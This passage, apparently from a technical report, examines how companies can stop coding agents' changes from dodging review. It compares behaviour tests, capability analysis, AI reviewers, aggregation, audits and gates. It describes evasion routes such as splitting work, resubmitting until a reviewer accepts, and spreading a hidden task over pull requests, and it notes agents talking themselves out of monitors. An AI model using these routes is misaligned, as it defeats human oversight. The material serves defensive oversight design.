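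Fuzzing can prove that two versions behave differently, but not that they behave the same. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing a clean result as evidence only about the behaviour the tests covered. If two versions differ on one input in a thousand, 2,000 random inputs have a 14% chance of missing the difference (0.999²⁰⁰⁰). If they differ on one input in a million, the chance is 99.8%. Real fuzzers improve on random inputs by looking for ones that run new parts of the code, but they would still be very unlikely to guess a secret value that activates a backdoor.

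Equivalence checking tries to cover every input. The tool turns both versions into logical formulas, then uses a program called a solver to search for an input on which they differ. Suppose a refactoring changes how a program finds the midpoint of two numbers, from a + (b − a)/2 to (a + b)/2. The two formulas are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but many programs store whole numbers in a form that can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a and b are both 1.5 billion, their sum is too large and the new version gives the wrong answer. Tests with small numbers would miss this, but a solver can find such a pair. If a solver proves instead that no differing input exists, the two versions always give the same output.

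Such proofs are hard to get for ordinary business software. A loop may repeat any number of times, so many tools check only a limited number of repeats. The solver has no formula for a database or outside service, so somebody has to describe how it behaves. The solver may also run out of time, in which case a cautious company would have to treat the change as unproved and send it to a reviewer.

Both methods usually ignore running time and memory use. Freund found the xz backdoor because logins were slow, which comparing outputs wouldn't have shown. The methods are also less useful for new features, which are supposed to change what a program does. A company could still use the comparison to test any change labeled as refactoring, and give it a lower risk tier and less checking only if the test finds no difference.

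### Comparing what a program can access

Capability comparison checks whether the new version of a program can do something the old one couldn't, such as use the network. Google released Capslock, a tool that does this for the programming language Go. *Capslock* (2023) illustrates the reasoning with a data analysis package, which shouldn't normally need the network, and a logging library, which shouldn't need to run code from elsewhere.

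Capslock builds a call graph from a program's source code and the packages it uses, and looks for any chain of calls that leads to a privileged function in Go's standard library, such as one that opens a file or starts another program. It then lists the capabilities it finds, such as FILES, NETWORK and EXEC. An add-on, Google's *capslock-git-diff* (2025), lists the capabilities added between two versions of a repository. Capslock has no category for credentials, so a reviewer would have to infer access to them from capabilities such as reading files or system settings.

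The comparison suits package updates, which may change a single line in a lock file but bring in thousands of lines of new code. Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* shows the result for malicious code from a 2022 attack. A small start-up function could read and change system settings, open files, use the network and run other programs. If an update gave a date formatter those abilities, the list would make that obvious.

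Capslock can raise false alarms because a chain of calls it finds may never run. Google's *Caveats* describes a function that reads a file only when its caller requests it. Capslock reports that every caller can read files, including those that never make the request. Some legitimate programs also need alarming capabilities. When Google ran Capslock on its own code, the tool found seven capabilities, including the ability to start other programs.

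Capslock can also miss changes in access. It can't follow calls into other programs or C code, but it reports those calls as capabilities, so a reviewer can see that they exist. It doesn't warn about data races, which are timing faults that can make a Go program call almost any function. Google's documentation lists these problems without error rates and warns that a program with exactly the expected capabilities can still do its job wrongly. The edit to the shop's `tidy_text` is an example, because it adds no capability.

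A larger gap is that many programs already have broad access. gRPC, a widely used communication library, has 250 direct links to network functions and 9 to functions that start other programs, according to deps.dev's *google.golang.org/grpc*. If an update made gRPC send data to a new address, the list of capabilities would look the same. Companies may also turn off the most useful warnings. The pkg.go.dev instructions for a Capslock-based build check advise most projects to ignore the noisy capabilities, and the sample settings ignore FILES and NETWORK.

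### AI reviewers and rewritten code

An AI reviewer can consider all of these questions at once and read the surrounding code to see how the program uses a change. But its verdict may also depend on features that don't affect what the code does. Researchers test this by rewriting code without changing its behaviour and checking whether the verdict changes.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six models trained to find security flaws. They rewrote C functions in 11 ways, such as renaming the function, reordering its inputs or adding comments. On the main dataset, average accuracy fell from 65.7% to 63.2%. Extra blank space made almost no difference, but adding a call to a function that does nothing cut one model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

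Training the models on rewritten code helped only when the test code had the same kind of rewriting, in which case they recovered 69% of their lost accuracy. With a different kind, their accuracy loss grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points. A company that trains its reviewer on known kinds of rewriting could therefore remain exposed to new ones.

Risse and Böhme also gave the models pairs of functions, one with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired. Average accuracy was 43.4%, while guessing would score 50%. A repair often changes only a line or two, and the models tended to give both versions the same verdict. A stable verdict therefore isn't enough, since a reviewer that flagged every change would never be affected by rewriting. *SoK* (2025) found little correlation between a model's ordinary accuracy and its resistance to rewriting.

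Later results for trained detectors are mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which renaming, reordering or reformatting made detection worse. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models also got worse, but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. UniXcoder had lost 4.3 points of accuracy in Risse and Böhme's main test, the most of the six models. Resistance to rewriting therefore seems to depend on the rewrites and data as well as the model. *LLMxCPG* (2025) guides a language model with a dependency graph of the code, but its robustness still varied between datasets.

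Two 2026 studies tested general-purpose language models. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 faulty refactorings made by code editors and asked models whether each new version still compiled and behaved the same. They then repeated the test with harmless additions to the code, such as an unused variable or a comment. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues applied one to five changes to short Python programs and asked models whether the result was equivalent to the original. In half of the cases, one of the changes altered behaviour.

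| Model and task | Original code, or one change | Rewritten code, or five changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faulty refactorings | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, faulty refactorings | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, equivalence, with written reasoning | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, equivalence, answer only | 98.3% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, equivalence, with written reasoning | 78.6% | 60.7% |

The strongest models were almost unaffected, at least when they could write out their reasoning. Qwen3's drop without written reasoning suggests that a company could weaken a good reviewer by asking it for only a yes or no. But the programs in both studies were tiny. Gheyi and colleagues' original programs averaged 11 lines, and the models may have seen some of the bugs in training, since the bug reports had been public for years.

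The researchers also didn't choose rewrites to mislead a particular reviewer, so an agent that keeps revising a change until a reviewer accepts it might find weaknesses that these tests missed. An agent might also get an unchanged diff accepted by resubmitting it, because GPT-5.4's verdicts, unlike a fixed rule's, can vary between runs. When GPT-5.4 judged the same 226 cases five times, it was right in some runs and wrong in others for 7.5% of them. A company could keep repeated attempts from succeeding this way by keeping the first verdict, or by running the review several times and treating any warning as final.

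GPT-5.4 missed a larger share of changes in behaviour when its randomness was turned down. Only 41 of the 226 faults were changes in behaviour. The rest stopped the program from compiling, which a compiler detects anyway. At its normal setting, GPT-5.4 wrongly said that behaviour was unchanged in 10 of 205 judgements, or 5%. At minimum randomness, it did so in 15 of 41, or 37%. GPT-5.4 is several versions old, so these rates may not apply to current models, but a company should measure the miss rate at the setting it will use.

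Rewriting code can also disrupt tasks that depend on understanding a review. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (Pirouzkhah, Serbout and Bacchelli, 2026) tested five AI tools that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment. It took cases each tool had solved and rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. In the worst combination of tool and rewriting, 45.3% of the revisions no longer matched the correct answer exactly, a measure that counts any unnecessary edit as a failure. Under a looser measure that accepts any revision with all the right edits, the worst drop was 25.8%, on a set of cases that all five tools had originally solved. The tools failed more often when the rewriting was close to the lines that needed revision.

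A reviewer may also be influenced by what the author says about the code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), AI judges were more likely to accept code with longer variable names or comments that claimed authority. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) cites research in which persuasive pull-request descriptions biased AI security reviews. Auto mode's classifier avoids some of this bias by ignoring the agent's explanations. A code reviewer could first judge the change without its description or comments, then read them to check whether they match the change.

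A model can reach a correct verdict with a poor understanding of the code. Mistral-Small-24B correctly judged equivalence in 94.7% of Saghatchian and colleagues' pairs, but when told that two programs differed, it identified the change responsible only 54.4% of the time. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore proposes that tests of AI reviewers check whether they find the actual flaw and support it with evidence from the repository. That evidence may be outside the changed lines. In the shop example, a reviewer that saw only the two new lines in `tidy_text` could not know that the login check uses them.

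### Which method catches what

The methods have different weaknesses against the four routes into a lower tier.

| Method | Splitting | Relocation | Indirection | False refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change-impact analysis | Small pieces don't reduce what each can reach | Caught if the graph includes the new location | Caught if no link is missing | Shows what is at risk, not whether behaviour changed |
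| Behaviour comparison | Proofs for every piece cover the whole; tests may miss small differences | Caught if the tests use the altered file | Caught if the inputs reveal the difference | Its main use |
| Capability comparison | New access appears in whichever piece adds it | Missed if the code moves to a package that already has the access | Missed unless the helper gains new access | Missed unless the program gains new access |
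| AI review | May miss a combined effect if it sees one piece at a time | Depends on which files it reads | Depends on whether it reads the callers | Good results on tiny programs |

Splitting is less effective here than against a line limit, but it can still work when each piece has a real effect that is acceptable on its own. In the earlier example of three services that each allow one more attempt, change-impact analysis might flag every diff because all three lead to the database, but a reviewer who looked at one diff at a time could still reasonably approve each one.

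The costs also differ.

| Method | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Change-impact analysis | Harmless edits to widely used code | Half a second or less for Assay on 1,142 files; detailed call graphs take longer |
| Differential testing | Outputs that vary anyway, such as the current time | Thousands of runs of both versions |
| Equivalence checking | Safe changes that the tool can't prove safe | Can run out of time without an answer |
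| Capability comparison | Calls that never happen in practice | Analysis of the program and every package it uses |
| AI review | 2 of 50 correct refactorings for GPT-5.4 | 25 seconds and 1.4 cents per small refactoring |

AI review costs more on real changes. Cloudflare's full reviews average $1.68 each. False alarms may matter more than cost, because reviewers stop paying attention to a tool that is often wrong. *Software Engineering at Google* says that researchers have traditionally focused on reducing misses, but developers often won't use a tool unless its false alarm rate is low.

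A company can save time and computation by using the quick methods to decide where to apply the slow ones. For the shop's helper, the dependency graph would identify the login check in well under a second. The company could then run the login tests on both versions and give the AI reviewer the login code along with the two changed lines. The tests would still miss the fault if none of their user names were longer than 20 characters, but the reviewer would have the code it needed to notice it.

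## Counting changes together, random audits and limits on damage

Several changes can each deserve a low risk tier but together deserve a higher one, as with the three services whose diffs combined to raise a database's maximum load from 8 requests to 27. Aggregation, which means judging such changes together, addresses this directly. It works only if a company links the right changes and judges their combined risk correctly, so companies also need ways to find or limit the damage when a classifier is wrong.

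### Measuring from the last reviewed version

To count changes together, a company can record the last version of each component that received a full review. When a new change arrives, a tool compares that version with the code as it would be after the merge, and the tier rule classifies the combined difference. Only a full review updates the recorded version, so changes that received a light check still count in later comparisons.

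Suppose changes of at most 100 lines skip review, and an author submits a 360-line change as four pieces of 90 lines.

| Piece | Lines in the piece | Lines changed since the last full review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | Skips review |
| 2 | 90 | 180 | Full review of all 180 lines |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | Skips review |
| 4 | 90 | 180 | Full review of all 180 lines |

Two reviews cover the whole change. The component never holds more than 100 unreviewed lines, no matter how the author divides the work. A tool could also test how the combined changes behave, which would reveal the extra load in the three-services example.

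Comparing only the start and end states misses temporary harm. If one diff makes a private folder public on Monday and another makes it private again on Tuesday, the combined difference is zero, even though anyone could have read the folder in between. So the company also has to keep judging each diff on its own.

It also has to decide which changes belong together, and every way of linking them leaves a gap.

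| Link changes by | What the count misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Task | One piece of work spread over several tasks |
| Author | Work shared between two agents; it also adds up one author's unrelated changes |
| Agent session | Work that continues in a new session |
| Affected component | Work spread over several components, as with the three services |

A dependency graph can narrow the last gap by treating everything that leads to the same database as one component.

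### How the law adds pieces together

For the cash reports described earlier, the US rule in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in or out during one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count together, and weekend deposits count towards the next business day. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that administers the rule, gives the example of someone who puts $5,000 into a personal account and later that day $6,000 into an employer's account. If the bank knows about both deposits, it must file a report.

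The rule depends on what the institution knows. The version for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, treats a casino as having the required knowledge if any employee has it through their work, including from reading the casino's logs. A company that runs coding agents is in a similar position, because its repository records every change even if each agent sees only its own session.

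Deposits are added together only within one business day, so a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the limit on both days. Only the offence of structuring can cover such a case. That offence depends on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI agent, so a company needs a counting rule that works without proof of intent.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) avoids a time limit by counting changes from a fixed starting point. A manufacturer must notify the agency before it sells a medical device with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, the FDA's nonbinding guidance, advises manufacturers to compare the new device with the one the agency most recently cleared, and to consider the cumulative effect of all changes since then. If a manufacturer shortens a device's battery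 life by 5% ten times, each version is almost the same as the one before, but the tenth has about 40% less battery life than the device the FDA cleared (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The European Court of Justice dealt with splitting in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), case C-392/96. A European directive required an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects because of their nature, size or location, and let countries set thresholds for some kinds of project. Ireland had set them by area: 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation. The Court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion in two ways. It had ignored nature and location, although even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place. It had also failed to ensure that "the objective of the legislation will not be circumvented by the splitting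 of projects".

Ireland's rule counted a new forest together with adjacent land only if the same applicant had planted that land in the previous three years, so several developers could plant side by side and each stay below 70 hectares. The case also shows how harm can accumulate without anyone planning it. In the Burren, a limestone region rich in archaeological remains, a survey found 59 recent reclamation sites covering 256 hectares. They averaged about 4 hectares each, and none had needed an assessment. The European Court of Justice considered them likely to have significant effects when taken together, and did not ask whether anyone had meant to avoid the rule. The European Commission, which brought the case, did not have to prove actual damage because the defect was in the wording of the Irish law.

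The Burren example supports counting code changes by affected component as well as by author. Several agents that never communicate can each make a small, reasonable edit to the same login code, and counting only by author would miss the total.

### Windows and false alarms

A monitor with a short window, which covers only recent turns, may fail to connect related events that are far apart. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of something that appears in the fifth turn of a conversation and again in the forty-fifth. But a long window can hide a sudden burst. If an agent breaks a rule in 5 of its last 10 actions after 490 clean ones, its overall rate is only 1%, while its recent rate is 50%. *SafeHarness* (2026) uses a recent-window rate for this reason. A company could use a short window to catch bursts and a count since the last full review to catch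 slow accumulation.

A count that never expires will eventually flag every active component. If ordinary work adds 20 lines a day to a component with a 100-line limit, the count passes the limit on the sixth working day and every six working days after that. Each review has some value because somebody reads the code, but it uses up time that the low tier was supposed to save. Changes do accumulate like this in ordinary development. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on chains of dependent pull requests because single tasks don't reflect that accumulation.

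Linking unrelated changes also causes false alarms. FinCEN has ruled that common ownership alone isn't enough reason to add together the cash transactions of separately incorporated businesses, and that the decision depends on all the facts. Similarly, a shared author or agent account is weak evidence that two diffs belong to one piece of work, while a shared task and a shared dependency would be stronger.

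Setting the threshold is hard because companies have plenty of records of ordinary work but few labelled examples of changes that add up to harm. A simple method may be enough, though. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that a simple calibrated threshold was competitive with more advanced statistical tests that accumulate evidence over time, at least on mathematical reasoning and deliberate attacks.

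### Monitors that judge the accumulated record

Judging an agent one step at a time fails for much the same reason as judging one diff at a time. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), a monitor had trouble judging computer-using agents, probably because a single low-level action rarely shows what the agent is doing. Researchers in 2026 measured how much the accumulated record of actions helps.

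*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient are all acceptable, and the violation is visible only to someone who knows where the report's contents came from. The paper's monitor therefore records which files each new file derives from.

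*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) considers harm from a user who splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies misuse spread over many user accounts. Its monitor scores each conversation, groups similar ones from different accounts, and passes a group to a language model only when enough suspicion has built up.

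| Test | Caught without the accumulated record | Caught with it | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, violations that depend on earlier steps | 20.0% | 86.2% | Not comparable |
| Pramod and colleagues, divided requests | 78.4% | 95.6% | At most 10% |
| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 75.0% | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 55% | 65.8% | 1.47% |

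The advantage is largest where single steps contain no evidence, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows. False alarms also remain a problem, since a rate of 1.47% across 27,200 harmless conversations means about 400 wrong refusals.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. The monitor that caught 95.6% of the divided requests usually raised its first alarm before the agent had done anything harmful. Its first alarm was well timed in only 16.6% of cases, and it did little better than guessing when the harm came from instructions planted in a tool's output. A monitor that had the same history but rated only the agent's own actions did much better on both timing and planted instructions. For code, this is a reason to judge what the combined diff does rather than search the record for suspicious requests.

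Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that a model reading the entire log and a model judging each session separately both lost about half their detection rate when the evidence lay only in the connection between sessions. A third version that kept only the 50 most telling fragments held up on both sets of tests, though each set had just 54 scenarios. The closest result for pull requests is from Hills and colleagues. As Pramod and colleagues summarise it, an agent that spread a hidden task over several pull requests evaded monitors that only saw more history, and only a monitor that tracked the build-up of suspicion caught it.

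Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that better training can't rescue a monitor that sees only single pieces. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that harmful and harmless traffic give to any set of observations. Then

share of harmful pieces caught − share of harmless pieces flagged ≤ ε

If ε is 0.02 and the monitor flags 5% of harmless pieces, it can catch at most 7% of harmful ones, however capable it is. In the paper's tests, an existing detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that researchers had simply cut up, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to about 0.5 when every piece looked ordinary, and joining the pieces end to end didn't help. A monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together into one object scored 1.0. This kind of check is easier for code, because the repository already contains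 the assembled program and the monitor doesn't have to guess how the pieces combine.

Human reviewers also need help seeing changes together. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse agents' actions, half of which were unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55.0% of the unsafe actions, compared with 32.5% for those who saw a full log in time order and 24.2% for those who saw a display that stated the combined consequence. The difference between the log and the combined display is uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

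### Random audits

An audit is a full review of a change that the classifier has already placed in a low tier. If a company audits each change at random with probability q, the chance that it audits at least one of n pieces is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a company randomly audits 10% of changes, a 360-line change split into four pieces has a 34% chance of at least one audit. A 20-line limit would require 18 pieces, which raises the chance to 85%. Audits therefore work best against the finest splitting, which size limits handle worst and agents can do most easily. To reach 85% with four pieces, the company would have to audit about 38% of changes.

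These figures assume that the audits are independent and that one audited piece reveals the whole change. The protection falls quickly without those assumptions.

| Situation, at a 10% audit rate | 4 pieces | 18 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, and one piece reveals the whole | 34% | 85% |
| Independent audits, but the auditor recognises the whole only half the time | 19% | 60% |
| One random draw covers all the pieces, for example because the company picks whole days to audit | 10% | 10% |

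Aggregation can largely repair the middle case if the auditor sees every linked change along with the selected one.

Even with a well-designed audit, splitting a change may still save time. In the invented company from the theory of gaming, a review takes 6 hours and a person needs 1.5 hours to split the 360-line change into four. If an audit only leads to the review that the author was avoiding, splitting takes 1.5 + 0.34 × 6, or about 3.6 hours on average, which is still less than 6. An audit that exposes splitting would have to add about 7 more hours of work for the author to cancel out the time saved. For an agent that needs a minute per extra piece, it would have to add about 11 hours for four pieces but only 44 minutes for 18. The company could add this time by sending all of that agent's work to full review for a while.

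It is unclear whether this would deter an agent. It might if the agent's training or instructions reflected the delay, but an agent that splits its work out of habit has no reason to respond. Audits are still useful because they find faults and give an estimate of the false negative rate, though a reliable estimate needs many audits. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented changes, 675 got light checking and 10 of those were risky. Randomly auditing a tenth of the 675 would find one risky change on average, and none about 35% of the time.

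Timing matters as well. An audit before the merge can stop a harmful piece, while an audit a week later can only discover it.

### Review by default and enforced permissions

Vercel's model labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of danger. Review by default reverses this, so a change gets a full review unless there is evidence that it is safe. The company still needs a way to recognise safe changes, but an unfamiliar kind of change is then delayed instead of skipping full review.

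The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and a gate outside the agent blocks all but the allowed actions. For one agent, the gate cut the share of cases in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little effect on legitimate work. Review by default is practical only if the company keeps good records, because when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

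A gate outside the agent also stops the agent from talking itself out of the rule, as OpenAI's agents did with their monitors. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns an application's normal behaviour from samples and enforces it as a set of permissions. It caught 18 of 20 violations, and half of its false rejections involved unusually long inputs or slow processing. Here too, stricter settings block more harmless actions. In tests of *Parallax* (2026), the default settings blocked none of 50 ordinary development actions and the strictest blocked 18, mostly because one classifier had learned from a different kind of text.

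Checking each action separately is enough if every check uses the running total. *ToolGate* (2026) sketches a proof that if a system starts safe and every permitted step keeps it safe, no sequence of permitted steps can make it unsafe. Suppose a gate refuses any change that would let one request cause more than 15 database requests. The first of the three diffs raises the maximum from 8 to 12 and passes. The second would raise it to 18, so the gate blocks it, however the author has divided the work. The proof holds only if every tool has the right condition, and nobody could write conditions that cover every way software can fail.

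### Caps, staged release and reversal

A volume cap limits how many actions an agent can take before a person reviews them. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) shows why this matters for irreversible actions, such as deleting a file or paying a refund. If each request carries a 5% risk of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval reaches 51% by the fourteenth request (1 − 0.95¹⁴). A cap of five requests would hold that chance to 23%. According to the paper, such calculations overstate the risk when some requests are much riskier than others.

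Caps limit the number of mistakes but not the size of each one. An agent that can start other agents could also exceed a per-session cap. Meta's published results don't separate the effect of RADAR's daily caps from that of its other checks, so the case for caps rests mainly on arithmetic.

Staged release limits how many users a fault can reach before someone notices it. The evidence comes mostly from the outages described earlier, and it is strongest for faults that show at once, like CrowdStrike's. Rare faults are harder to catch. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking each machine per day, a one-day trial on 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. A fault triggered only by particular data can pass every stage, as Google's did. Splitting also makes faults harder to stop, because engineers who see a failure while eighteen small releases overlap may not know which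 one to halt.

Quick reversal is the last resort. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) proposes it for the files in which a personal agent stores its long-term memory. Ordinary conversations can gradually loosen the safety settings in those files through edits that each look harmless. StateGuard, the paper's defence, inspects the new lines after every interaction and restores the earlier version if they look risky. It therefore still relies on a classifier, but one that checks changes after they are made.

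Reverting an agent's change doesn't always undo the harm. A company can't recall data that an agent has sent to an outsider, and it may be unable to recover a payment or a deleted file that had no backup, so permissions and caps have to limit these actions beforehand. Faulty code can also spread before anyone reverts it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write less secure code when the related code around them is insecure, so agents can repeat a single accepted flaw in later changes. Reverting the original diff wouldn't remove those copies, so engineers would have to search for them separately.
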